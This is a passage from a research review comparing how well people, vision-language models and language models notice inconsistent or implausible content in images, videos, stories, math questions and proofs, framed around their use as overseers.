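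People's overall accuracy depends heavily on which pictures they are shown. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested people on 120 difficult images and found that they were right 54% of the time, barely above chance. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) found that the collective verdicts of a Reddit forum were right 72% of the time. The forum missed 24 of 119 AI-generated items and judged 55 of 166 real ones to be AI-generated. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults averaged 85% on portraits. Those in their twenties reached 88.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in July 2026, scored 92.8% on the same images.

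None of these figures measures how well people judge whether a picture makes sense as a whole. Someone can correctly identify a picture as AI-generated from the waxy skin without noticing the slack guitar strings.

Training can help people tell real images from AI-generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the five kinds of flaw. Accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval for the gain 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from mistaking fewer real photographs for AI-generated images, and there was no clear improvement on the AI-generated images themselves. In their comments, the analysts mentioned functional flaws somewhat more often after the lesson, but the share that mentioned violations of physics fell from 20% to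 7%. The lesson may have made them better at recognising real photographs without making them much better at finding flaws in AI-generated images.

### Errors that suit the story

In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson report that most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The participants had been warned that some questions might contain a mistake, and they read each one aloud, so they had not misread the name. People miss the error only if the wrong name is similar enough to the right one. Nobody is fooled when the question names Nixon, and van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found that Moses fools more people than Adam, who has less in common with Noah. Many researchers have replicated this "Moses illusion" with other questions. Reder and Kusbit (1991) found that it persisted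 even when people had studied the correct facts shortly beforehand. They concluded that people compare a question with what they remember and accept a partial match.

Barton and Sanford (1993), in *A Case Study of Anomaly Detection*, showed that the surrounding story also affects whether people notice a mistake. They told readers that an aeroplane had crashed on the border between France and Spain, then asked where the survivors should be buried. Only about a third objected that survivors are alive. When the story was about a bicycle accident instead, about four in five did. The mistake was the same, but people expect to read about survivors after an air crash and not after a bicycle accident. Hannon and Daneman (2004) found the same failure with similar passages, and weaker readers were more prone to it.

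"Bury the survivors" is wrong by itself, unlike three statements that conflict only when read together. Someone who read only the phrase would have a good chance of noticing the error. The story makes it harder to see, so more context can make an overseer worse at catching a local flaw if it leads the overseer to read less carefully.

Readers notice some conflicts between distant parts of a text. In *Updating a Mental Model* (1993), Albrecht and O'Brien described a character, Mary, who in one version was a strict vegetarian. Several sentences later, after the story had moved on, she ordered a cheeseburger. The order fits the sentences around it and conflicts only with the earlier description. Readers took longer to read about the order in this version than in versions where the description suited a cheeseburger or didn't mention Mary's diet. Other experiments have replicated this slowdown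 many times, including with other characters and traits.

But a reader who slows down has not necessarily objected. In a 1998 follow-up, O'Brien and colleagues told readers that Mary had since stopped being a vegetarian. Readers still slowed down at the cheeseburger, though less than before, when there was no longer any inconsistency. Reading about her order seems to bring the old description back to mind whether or not it still applies. These delays, like long looks at odd objects in scenes, can't be compared directly with results from studies of the Moses illusion, where researchers counted spoken objections.

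### When experts sense that something is wrong

Radiologists can detect that a whole image is abnormal without finding the part responsible, which is the reverse of what people do with the survivors. In *The Gist of the Abnormal* (2013), Evans, Wolfe and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image seemed, then marked the likely position of the abnormality on an empty outline. Their d′ for telling abnormal images from normal ones was about 1, whereas people without medical training did not differ reliably from chance. But the radiologists did no better than chance at locating the abnormality.

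In a 2016 study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists detected cancer at above-chance rates even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. Glimpsing a tumour and forgetting its position is therefore unlikely to fully explain their performance. They also did not need to compare the two breasts for symmetry. The signal seems to be a property of the tissue as a whole that radiologists have learned to recognise from the many mammograms they have read.

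Other experiments support this finding. Kundel and Nodine (1975) reported that ten radiologists recognised 70% of abnormal chest X-rays after a fifth of a second, and 97% with unlimited time. Brennan and colleagues (2018) found that detection was above chance in another group of radiologists, even for mammograms taken before any visible sign of cancer. Evans and Wolfe co-authored the 2018 study, so it was not a fully independent replication.

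The ability is real but weak. With a neutral criterion, a d′ of 1 means catching about 69% of abnormal images and wrongly flagging about 31% of normal ones. That may justify a second look, but a clinic could not rely on it for a diagnosis. An AI overseer with a similar sense might correctly suspect a patch or a plan without being able to identify the faulty step. A test that scored only whether the overseer located the flaw would not measure this ability.

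People may judge a whole partly by how closely it resembles typical examples, which would explain the results for both the radiologists and the readers. They would detect flaws that make the whole look unusual and overlook flaws that are typical of the subject. Radiologists could detect cancer because it apparently changes the look of breast tissue, while readers could overlook a flaw involving survivors because any report of an air crash might mention them. No experiment here tested the two effects together, so this is a conjecture.

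Experts can also miss things that are out of place. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that 24 radiologists were searching for small nodules. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although it was about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

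## Do vision-language models notice what does not belong?

In 2018, Bayat and colleagues tracked people's eye movements over SCEGRAM photographs and ran neural networks on the same pictures. The networks recognised objects and scenes less accurately when something was out of place, but they could output only labels, which couldn't indicate whether a picture made sense. Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, so they can also describe a problem or give a verdict. Researchers have since tested whether these models can name an odd object, find a flaw and judge a whole scene.

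### Naming an object that does not fit

An overseer can hardly notice that an object doesn't belong if it misidentifies the object. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each of about 1,900 ordinary photographs. In one photograph of an office, they replaced a laptop with a large piece of ham. They then marked the region where the replacement was and asked several small open models to name the object in it.

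The models were correct about 80% of the time when the object was the original or a newly generated one of the same kind. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a different object that suited the scene well, and to about 40% for objects that suited it moderately or badly. So the mismatch with the scene seems to account for only about ten points of the drop. The rest may have occurred because the replacement objects were harder to recognise.

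The models were better at naming objects that fit the scene poorly when visual noise hid the background, and they improved further with more noise. When moderate noise covered the object instead, they still named original objects about half the time but almost never named replacements, which suggests that they were guessing from the scene. Like Biederman's first experiment, this result doesn't show whether the observer noticed anything wrong.

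Larger and newer models also tend to give the expected answer rather than the one shown in a picture. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,500 pictures of situations that are rare but possible. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models answered 114.

Each model answered the multiple-choice questions first without the pictures, to show what it expected, and then with them. After Ma and colleagues removed the few questions that a model had answered correctly without the picture, GPT-5.5 was right on 70%, Gemini 3 Flash on 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66%. When GPT-5.5 was wrong, it repeated the answer it had given without the picture nearly 90% of the time. If it had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, it would have repeated that answer only a third of the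 time. In these cases the model can't flag the flaw because it has misread the picture, for example by reading 110 as 114.

A model that correctly recognizes both the object and the scene may still miss a mismatch, since it also has to compare them. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports what models guessed when they saw an object without its background. InternVL named a scene that was plausible for the object it named in 84% of trials, and LLaVA did so in 62%. The models apparently do not always derive one answer from the other.

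### Finding what is wrong

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find an anomaly themselves. The researchers asked eight models to describe anything anomalous in 309 anomalous and 52 normal photographs and screenshots from Reddit. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported anomalies that are real) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the model reports). The models averaged 37 out of 100, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 51. In a separate task, the researchers told the models what the anomaly was and asked why it was odd. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 85% of the explanations correct on average.

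The 48-point difference between these scores doesn't measure the gap between knowing and noticing, because every spurious report lowers F1, whereas the explanation score is plain accuracy. A model might also explain many anomalies from the description alone. But models explained the anomalies they had missed almost as well as those they had found (the average difference was about 3 percentage points), so a lack of common sense can't account for most of the misses. Missing objects were among the hardest anomalies to detect (28%) and the easiest to explain (95%). AI judges of medical notes also had trouble detecting omitted facts.

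The models also raised false alarms for different reasons. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms came from poor reasoning about something normal, and most of the rest came from misperceiving the picture. Another model flagged the star beside a lift button, which is a common sign for the ground floor.

The models tested in CAVE are now old. In *LADBench*, Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on more than 1,000 AI-generated pictures, such as a mailbox in the middle of a road or a toddler feeding an alligator at a zoo. They first sent each picture with no text. If the reply did not mention the anomaly, they sent the picture again in a second round and said that something was wrong with it. They also tried both approaches on 100 normal photographs. The table shows the share of anomalies that each model had found by the end of the second round.

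| Model | Anomalies found with no text | Anomalies found after both rounds | Normal photographs faulted with no text | Normal photographs faulted after being told something was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 73% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 78% | 1% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 69% | 3% | 80% |

The results with no text probably understate what the models can notice, because nobody had asked them to look for problems. A model may describe a toddler with an alligator without mentioning the danger. The false alarms after the warning are also hard to interpret, because the researchers had told the models something untrue and the models went along with it in most of their replies. With a gentler prompt that suggested an anomaly and told the models to look closely, GPT-5 reported a problem in only 1% of the normal photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 36% and Gemini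 3 Flash in 56%.

A d′ calculated from this table would be misleading, because a model had to name the right anomaly to score a hit, but naming any anomaly in a normal photograph counted as a false alarm. Also, the normal pictures were phone photographs, often of landscapes, while the anomalous ones were AI-generated. The misses after the warning are more informative. Even when told there was an anomaly, the models failed to find it in between 22% and 31% of cases, which a reluctance to criticise can't explain. Kondapalli and colleagues chose anomalies that they thought would be obvious to people, but did not measure how many of them people find.

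Unplanned flaws in AI-generated pictures would make a more natural test, but someone has to list them first. *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (Tan, Ming and colleagues, 2025) used a system based on GPT-4o to propose anomalies in 21,539 pictures, and people then accepted or rejected each proposal. GPT-4o then scored .51 on a version of F1, compared with .41 for GPT-5 and .40 for o3.

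This doesn't show that GPT-4o was better at finding flaws. The score depended on how closely a model's wording matched the reference descriptions, which GPT-4o had drafted. The people who checked those descriptions could remove false anomalies but not add missing ones, so a model that noticed an anomaly GPT-4o had overlooked would have lost points for it.

### Objects that conflict between two views

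In most of these pictures, a viewer can point to one thing that looks wrong. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, tested something closer to global inconsistency. They took three views of the same computer-rendered room, cut an object out of the third view, and pasted it over the same object in the second. The pasted object had the right shape and texture, but its angle was wrong for that camera position. People and models saw the first view, with letters marking the objects, and the altered second view, and had to give the letter of the object that did not match.

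People were right on 84.8% of 615 pairs, compared with 34.2% for GPT-5 and 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random guessing would give about 8%. More reasoning did not help GPT-5, whose score fell from 34.2% at low effort to 30.2% at high effort.

The researchers checked whether GPT-5 was just finding traces of the editing. When they cut out an object and pasted it back unchanged, which left traces but no inconsistency, GPT-5 chose that object 15% of the time. When they changed nothing, it chose the equivalent object 14% of the time. So the traces did not help it, but its real advantage over guessing was smaller than the 8% baseline suggests.

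Some pasted objects looked wrong even in a single view, such as a chair with two legs in the air. When the pasted object was tilted, people found it 86% of the time and GPT-5 found it 35% of the time. When it stood roughly level, those rates fell only to 80% and 30%. Most of the gap between people and GPT-5 therefore remains when the altered view alone contains few clues.

People did much worse with the false shadows in the city scenes, which also require a comparison across the picture. People evidently check some relations well and others badly, and models may have different strengths. The test with two views doesn't measure false alarms, because everyone knew that exactly one object was wrong.

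### Does a warning improve sensitivity?

A video can break physical rules even when each frame looks fine, as when water pours into a glass and the level does not rise. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, asked models whether videos were physically plausible and found that the answers depended heavily on what the models were told about the source. When told that the videos were AI-generated, the models caught more of the implausible ones but also rejected more of the plausible ones.

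The published accuracies are enough to calculate whether this reflected better sensitivity (d′) or a shifted criterion (c). They come from 535 implausible and 650 plausible videos in an existing collection, *Impossible Videos*. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a model given no information about the video's source, and the figure after it is for the same model when the researchers told it the video was generated.

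| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | .52 → .87 | .23 → .52 | 0.8 → 1.1 | 0.3 → −0.6 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | .65 → .90 | .22 → .48 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 0.2 → −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | .53 → .65 | .26 → .30 | 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | .46 → .61 | .05 → .18 | 1.5 → 1.2 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | .51 → .56 | .12 → .13 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 0.6 → 0.5 |

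The change was mostly in the criterion, which fell for all five models, by about half a point on average, making them more likely to call a video implausible. Average sensitivity rose only from about 1.1 to 1.2, and it fell for one model. The smallest InternVL model may have become somewhat better at telling the videos apart, but its hit rate rose mainly because it called more videos implausible, including plausible ones.

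Even these values of d′ may overstate how well the models judge physical plausibility. Every plausible video in the collection was real and every implausible one was generated, so a model could do well by recognising generated footage without considering the physics. Wang and colleagues therefore made a new test with 250 implausible videos, all generated, and 250 plausible ones, some real and some generated. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B further on pairs of plausible and implausible videos. On the new test, its hit rate rose from .57 to .76 and its false-alarm rate fell from .14 to .11. Its d′ therefore rose from about 1.3 to 1.9, so training improved sensitivity, whereas a warning had mostly moved the threshold. However, the training pairs still matched real videos with generated ones, so part of the improvement could come from learning to recognise generated footage.

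Training can also shift only the criterion. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ImplausiBench, a benchmark of 150 pairs of videos. Each pair has one real video and one generated video that starts from the same frame and then breaks a physical rule. The model LLaVA-NeXT at first called 10% of the generated videos and 1% of the real ones implausible. Ordinary further training raised these rates to 83% and 55%. The model's d′ stayed at about 0.9, so it went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting too much without getting better at telling the videos apart.

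TRAVL, a training method that helps a model follow objects from frame to frame, gave a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 43%. That is a d′ of about 1.2, but 150 videos of each kind are too few to show that sensitivity really improved.

Larger commercial models also tended to accept implausible videos. When Motamed and colleagues had people check the models' explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about all of the real videos but only 41% of the implausible ones. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the real videos and 33% of the implausible ones. An answer had to describe correctly what happened to count as right, so the models may have rejected some of the implausible videos they failed on, but for the wrong reason.

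Sensitivity looks worse on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen good video above a randomly chosen bad one, so chance is .5. Many models were close to chance when asked directly whether a video was physically plausible, and the average for individual models was .53, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.1. Moving the threshold can't make a model with so little sensitivity an effective overseer. An evaluator that combined several models with automatic measurements, such as whether objects vanished during the video, reached .72.

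These systems may already contain the visual information needed for a better verdict. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into numbers for a larger model to process. They detected physical violations from how these numbers changed between frames, with 98.3% accuracy on one benchmark and 93.3% on another, without training the encoders further. GPT-4o and Gemini were near chance. This suggests that at least some models have the relevant information but fail to use it, although the encoders in GPT-4o and Gemini may differ from those tested.

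### Clues from how the test was made

A model can pass a consistency test without checking consistency if the wording of the question or the method used to create the flaw reveals the answer. Motamed and colleagues looked for clues in the wording by giving models multiple-choice questions without the videos. GPT-4o answered 51% of the questions from *Impossible Videos* correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Most of the options described something implausible, so a model could narrow them down without watching. The researchers rewrote the options for ImplausiBench to remove such clues, and GPT-4o scored about 22% on it, compared with 14% expected from guessing.

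*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models learn to recognize the method used to create a flaw instead of the flaw itself. The study used 500 simple scenes, each rendered in one correct version and ten versions with different violations, such as a floating object, a missing reflection or a shadow that falls the wrong way. Many of the violations can be made in more than one way. For example, either moving the light or pasting in a shadow from another version of the scene can produce a false shadow.

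The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on violations made by one method and then tested it on new scenes. Its macro-F1, here the average F1 over the ten kinds of violation and the correct pictures, was 64.0 when the violations were made by the same method. The score fell to 52.4 with unfamiliar objects, materials and lighting, and to 40.8 when the scenes looked familiar but the same violations were made by an unfamiliar method. So the model had partly learned to recognise side effects of the training method, such as a faint edge around a pasted shadow.

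Part of the low score comes from fine distinctions between labels. In an earlier trial, the model labelled every case of impossible overlap as a floating object, so it noticed the flaw but misnamed it. But the model also got worse at simply judging pictures "consistent" or "violated" when they were made with the unfamiliar method, and its macro-F1 fell from 94.8 to 77.9. People scored 96.0 on that judgment and 82.0 on naming the violation, but they were tested only on pictures made with the familiar method.

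Before training, the same model had flagged 97% of the flawed pictures and 98% of the correct ones, so it could not usefully tell them apart. It flagged too much, whereas the models that accepted nearly every video flagged too little. Whether a vision-language model leans towards accepting or flagging therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

### Semantic and physical violations

Few tests compare an object in the wrong setting with an object that breaks physical rules. The closest is the ContraSense benchmark, which Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* It contains 4,698 AI-generated pictures, each with at least one of five kinds of oddity. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60%, while people scored 96%.

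The gap is smaller than it looks. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions about it correctly, and four of these are about the objects themselves and their colour, number and placement. If errors on the six questions were independent, a score of 60% would mean that about 92% of individual answers were right. GPT-4.1 scored 86% on ordinary pictures, but that test had questions about what objects are for instead of questions about oddity, so the two tests were not quite the same.

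| Kind of oddity | Example | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A wooden boat in a bathroom | 55% | 62% |
| Attribute | A black banana | 52% | 59% |
| Size | A cat taller than buildings | 52% | 62% |
| Physics | A glass of water floating in mid-air | 51% | 62% |
| Function or state | A burning ice cube | 40% | 45% |

All eight models scored higher on objects in the wrong setting than on physically impossible scenes, by margins ranging from less than 1 percentage point to about 7. This doesn't show that models notice semantic violations more easily, because the two groups contain different pictures, some pictures have several kinds of oddity, and most of the questions can be answered without noticing any oddity. SCEGRAM's paired design avoids the first two problems, but none of the benchmarks described here uses such a design for both kinds of violation.

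Six of the eight models, including all four commercial ones, scored lowest on oddities of function or state. This group apparently has only about 110 pictures, since every model's score on it is a multiple of 1/110, but the drop for GPT-4.1 is too large to dismiss easily. People who saw AI-generated photographs for only one second also did worst on functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings. In both cases, each object may look ordinary until the viewer thinks about how it works.

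### Results from newer models

GPT-5.5 is the newest model in the odd-image tests above, and visual judgement appears to have improved quickly during 2026. *Physis-Lang* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's ratings of physical realism in generated videos agreed with human judgement in most cases, whereas an older automatic evaluator had given similar middling scores to videos that differed greatly in realism. GPT-5.5's agreement with humans is hard to reconcile with the near-chance results from *PhysicsLENS*, but the two studies used different models and videos. A model can also rank obviously good and bad videos correctly while missing a single violation in an otherwise convincing one.

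On portraits, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat young adults in both accuracy and sensitivity, so their advantage did not come simply from calling more faces fake. The models saw four labelled examples first. But a model could become excellent at detecting fake portraits without getting any better at noticing that two views supposedly of one room cannot show the same room.

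## Do language models notice when a story, a proof or a plan does not hold together?

A picture shows all its parts at once, but two contradictory statements in a text can be thousands of words apart, and each may read well on its own. Researchers have tested whether language models notice such flaws in stories, descriptions of single events, mathematics and plans. Few of these tests compare how well models notice flaws in the whole and flaws in a part, though some come close.

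### Plot holes in stories

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, study plot holes, such as Dr Watson's war wound, which is in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his knee in the next. They count a statement as an error if the rest of the story, together with what readers know about the world, implies that it is false. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, adds such errors to short stories written by people. Suppose that one of these stories features a ferryman who can't swim. The method would work like this:

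1. A language model divides the story into three acts.
2. It lists facts that the first act establishes, and keeps those that matter moderately to the later plot. One is that the ferryman can't swim.
3. It rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. In the new version the ferryman swims well, and in the third act he dives in to save a child.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so a man who can't swim now dives into a river.
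5. GPT-4o sees the story with the altered lines marked and judges whether they contradict the rest. The story stays only if GPT-4o says yes in at least four of five attempts.
6. At least three people check each remaining story, and the majority decides.

Each piece of the finished story comes from a version that made sense, so a reader who saw only one piece would find little wrong with it. About 70% of the stories that people checked passed, leaving 207. Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unaltered stories, and the full set averaged 731 words per story. Models had to detect whether each story contained an error and, if it did, identify a sentence that was wrong and one that it contradicted. Nine students of English did the same task on 50 of the stories. The researchers also built a set of 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words.

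In the table, each arrow points from the figure for the short stories to the figure for the long ones. The false-alarm rates and d′ are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Reader | Hit rate | Flaw correctly located | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | .64 | – | .12 | 1.5 |
| o1 | .42 → .29 | .32 → .12 | .02 → .09 | 1.9 → 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .83 → .77 | .64 → .33 | .31 → .64 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
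| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | .87 → .81 | .72 → .46 | .41 → .70 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | .45 → .48 | .33 → .21 | .18 → .37 | 0.8 → 0.3 |

The best models told flawed short stories from sound ones about as well as the students did, but some models objected more readily than others. The students and o1 rarely objected to a sound story but missed many flawed ones. The Claude models caught most of the flawed stories but also objected to many sound ones. The students read too few stories to show whether o1 was really better than they were.

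Models were much worse at telling flawed stories from sound ones when the stories were long. The two Claude models still flagged about four in five flawed stories, but they also flagged about two thirds of the sound ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet located the real plot hole in only a third of the flawed stories. So longer text led these two models to flag the wrong thing more often, not to accept stories too readily. Some of the drop may come from the material, since the long set contains only fairy tales and nobody tested people on it. Within the short set, 13 of 14 models also did slightly but significantly worse on longer stories.

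Many false alarms came from misreading the story. Models mistook a character's pretended kindness for an error, lost count of who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. The students seldom made such mistakes and mostly overlooked details. A few of the models' objections to supposedly sound stories were fair. People checked 37 of these objections from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and upheld 8, and Ahuja and colleagues removed such stories before scoring.

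A model had partly written the flawed stories but not the sound ones, so the models being tested might have recognised the rewriting instead of the plot hole. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well when the sound stories were fully rewritten ones. They did much worse when the sound stories were flawed ones to which GPT-4o had added an explanation meant to remove the contradiction. Similarly, readers slowed down at Mary's cheeseburger even after learning that she was no longer a vegetarian. But nobody checked that the added explanations worked, so some of those stories may still have been flawed.

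In the step 5 filtering, where the altered lines were marked, GPT-4o recognised each of the 207 plot holes in at least four of five attempts. Without the marks and without step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 51% of the same stories and correctly located the flaw in 34%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the conflict rather than understanding it. This rough comparison favours the marked version, because the filter had removed every story on which GPT-4o failed with the marks. People also rejected about 30% of the stories GPT-4o had approved, so it was quick to agree that marked lines were wrong.

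### Novels and planted contradictions

Benchmarks from 2026 use much longer texts, mostly to test how well models write them. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, in which models write stories from 2,000 prompts and an automated judge looks for 19 kinds of contradiction. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) extends the benchmark from stories of about 10,000 words to stories of 100,000, the length of a novel, and also tests the judge.

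In one test, each of 120 AI-written stories contained two inserted statements that openly conflicted, up to 101,000 words apart. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions, 119 of them under the right category, and the distance between the statements made no measurable difference. An earlier, weaker judge scored 93% on stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but 53% on stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words.

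A capable model can thus connect two distant statements in a novel, at least when they are conspicuous. Each pair shared a distinctive marker that appeared nowhere else in the story, which may have helped. Wan and Chen note that the result does not show whether a model would catch subtle contradictions. The judge also wrongly reported a contradiction of the relevant type in 6 of the 24 control stories, where the inserted statements agreed with each other.

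Finding one planted contradiction is also easier than finding all the natural ones. When a judge read complete stories by an earlier version of Wan and Chen's story-writing system, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions per 20,000-word story and 9.3 per 100,000-word story, only two and a half times as many in five times as much text. Wan and Chen conclude that a judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. Their later results support this, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro found about as many errors per word in the longest stories as in the shorter ones when told to report only those that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words.

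### Signals that do not reach the verdict

People can slow down when they read an inconsistency, even if they don't mention it, and something similar happens in models. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), de Langis, Öncel and colleagues gave six open models 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from experiments on human readers. The stories in each pair differed only in one passage, which agreed with a later sentence in one story and conflicted with it in the other.

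The models' ratings barely distinguished the two versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, four of the six models rated the coherent stories less than one point higher on average. Llama 3.1 70B showed the largest gap, with 6.5 for coherent stories and 4.6 for incoherent ones. But all six models gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it conflicted with the earlier passage. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity at the end of that sentence told the versions apart with 80% to 96% accuracy. By the end of the story, its accuracy fell to between 60% and 82%.

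The models may have detected the conflict but lost that information before giving a rating. But the classifier had the advantages of being trained on labelled examples and being given the sentence to examine. It may also have detected surprise, which is common in good stories, rather than incoherence.

The models seemed more sensitive to a conflict with a setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to a conflict with a character's established habits. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely more on general knowledge than on earlier details in the story. If so, they would notice global implausibility more easily than global inconsistency. The classifier's results support this, but the probabilities support it less than they first appear to. Conflicts with a setting raised perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) by more points than conflicts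 with a character's habits, but sentences in the setting stories were less expected even without the conflict. On the original 18 pairs, average perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2 for both kinds of conflict, depending on the model.

They also say that people show no such difference, but they base this on similar average reading times for the two kinds of story. They do not compare how much an inconsistency slowed readers down in each kind, which would show readers' sensitivity.

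### Impossible or merely unlikely?

An overseer also needs to recognize events that can't happen. Kauf and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that language models gave to similar sentences. The models nearly always gave a higher probability to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They less reliably gave likely events a higher probability than unlikely ones.

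Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, argue that language models' ability to recognise impossible events is fragile. They separated three things that often go together: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and how closely its words relate to the rest of the sentence. Under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car receiving a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Only the explorer could conceivably write a ticket, but brakes are more closely related to cars. Readers who accepted that the survivors of an air crash should be buried made a similar mistake, because the word "survivors" fits a story about a crash.

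A model's probabilities may differ from its answers to direct questions, so a model that assigns the brake a higher probability might still answer correctly if asked whether brakes can write tickets. Models do seem to contain information about how plausible events are. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that the internal activity that separates probable from improbable events also tracks people's ratings of how likely events are.

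Even a perfect estimate of likelihood would miss some distinctions that people make. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated the likelihood of both as close to zero. For example, lifting a piano by thought is impossible, while lifting it with last Tuesday makes no sense.

General knowledge can also lead a model to miss a flaw. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models to list every claim in a summary that its source did not support. The best model achieved an F1 of .67. The models often accepted a claim that was true but absent from the source, apparently because it matched information from their training. They also tended to report details missing from the summary as errors, although they were told to check only the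 claims in it. AI judges often overlooked omissions in the medical notes, but the two findings are compatible because a model can flag harmless omissions and still miss an important one.

### Mathematical questions and answers

A mathematical question can be faulty before anyone tries to answer it. If it describes a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8 centimetres, each length is possible and so is any pair of them, but no triangle has all three. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathDebugger*, collected 2,000 faulty questions of four kinds:

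- Expression errors, such as an ambiguous reference.
- Missing conditions, so that nobody can solve the question.
- Contradictory conditions, as in the triangle.
- Unrealistic results, such as half a person.

The benchmark also includes 2,000 sound questions and 2,000 answers, 610 of which are wrong because of errors in expression, logic or calculation. Its contradictory questions are globally inconsistent and its unrealistic ones are globally implausible, so it could show whether models miss these more often than badly worded questions. But the published detection scores combine all four kinds of question.

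o3 had the best macro-F1 on the answers, 55 out of 100, where guessing would give about 33. But all the answers were wrong, and the score measures how well a model named the type of error. The table lists a higher score for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which is probably a mistake, since the same numbers appear among its scores for questions.

When models only had to detect wrong answers, the highest accuracy on the easier set was 82%, from Qwen2.5-72B. Approving every answer would have scored 80%, because 80% of the answers were correct. The published accuracy and F1 imply that Qwen2.5-72B caught about 46% of the wrong answers and rejected about 8% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1.3.

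Liang and colleagues conclude that models detect faulty answers more easily than faulty questions. This may also reflect the mix of items, since half of the questions were faulty but less than a third of the answers were. For o1, d′ works out at about 1.3 on easier questions and 1.5 on harder ones, and about 1.1 and 1.6 on the corresponding answers, which shows no clear difference between questions and answers.

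Experts did not always agree on which questions were contradictory either. On the harder questions, their agreement was .69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was the lowest figure for any type of faulty question. The labels in a benchmark for global inconsistency may therefore be open to dispute, even in mathematics.

### Proofs with bad steps

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a very simple logical language. Each step states a conclusion and names at most five earlier statements that are supposed to imply it, and a program can check whether they do. The researchers took one bad step from each logically flawed proof by the nine strongest models, 928 steps in total, and asked the model that had written each step whether its conclusion followed.

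The models rejected all 928 and, on average, rated the mistakes between trivial and easy. In one proof, GPT-5.2 had concluded that A15 was true because "A16 or A15" was true, which is wrong because A16 alone could be true. The researchers did not ask about correct steps in the same way, so the models might simply have been inclined to say no. But the models also gave counterexamples, cases where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and a model can't produce a valid one just by being inclined to say no.

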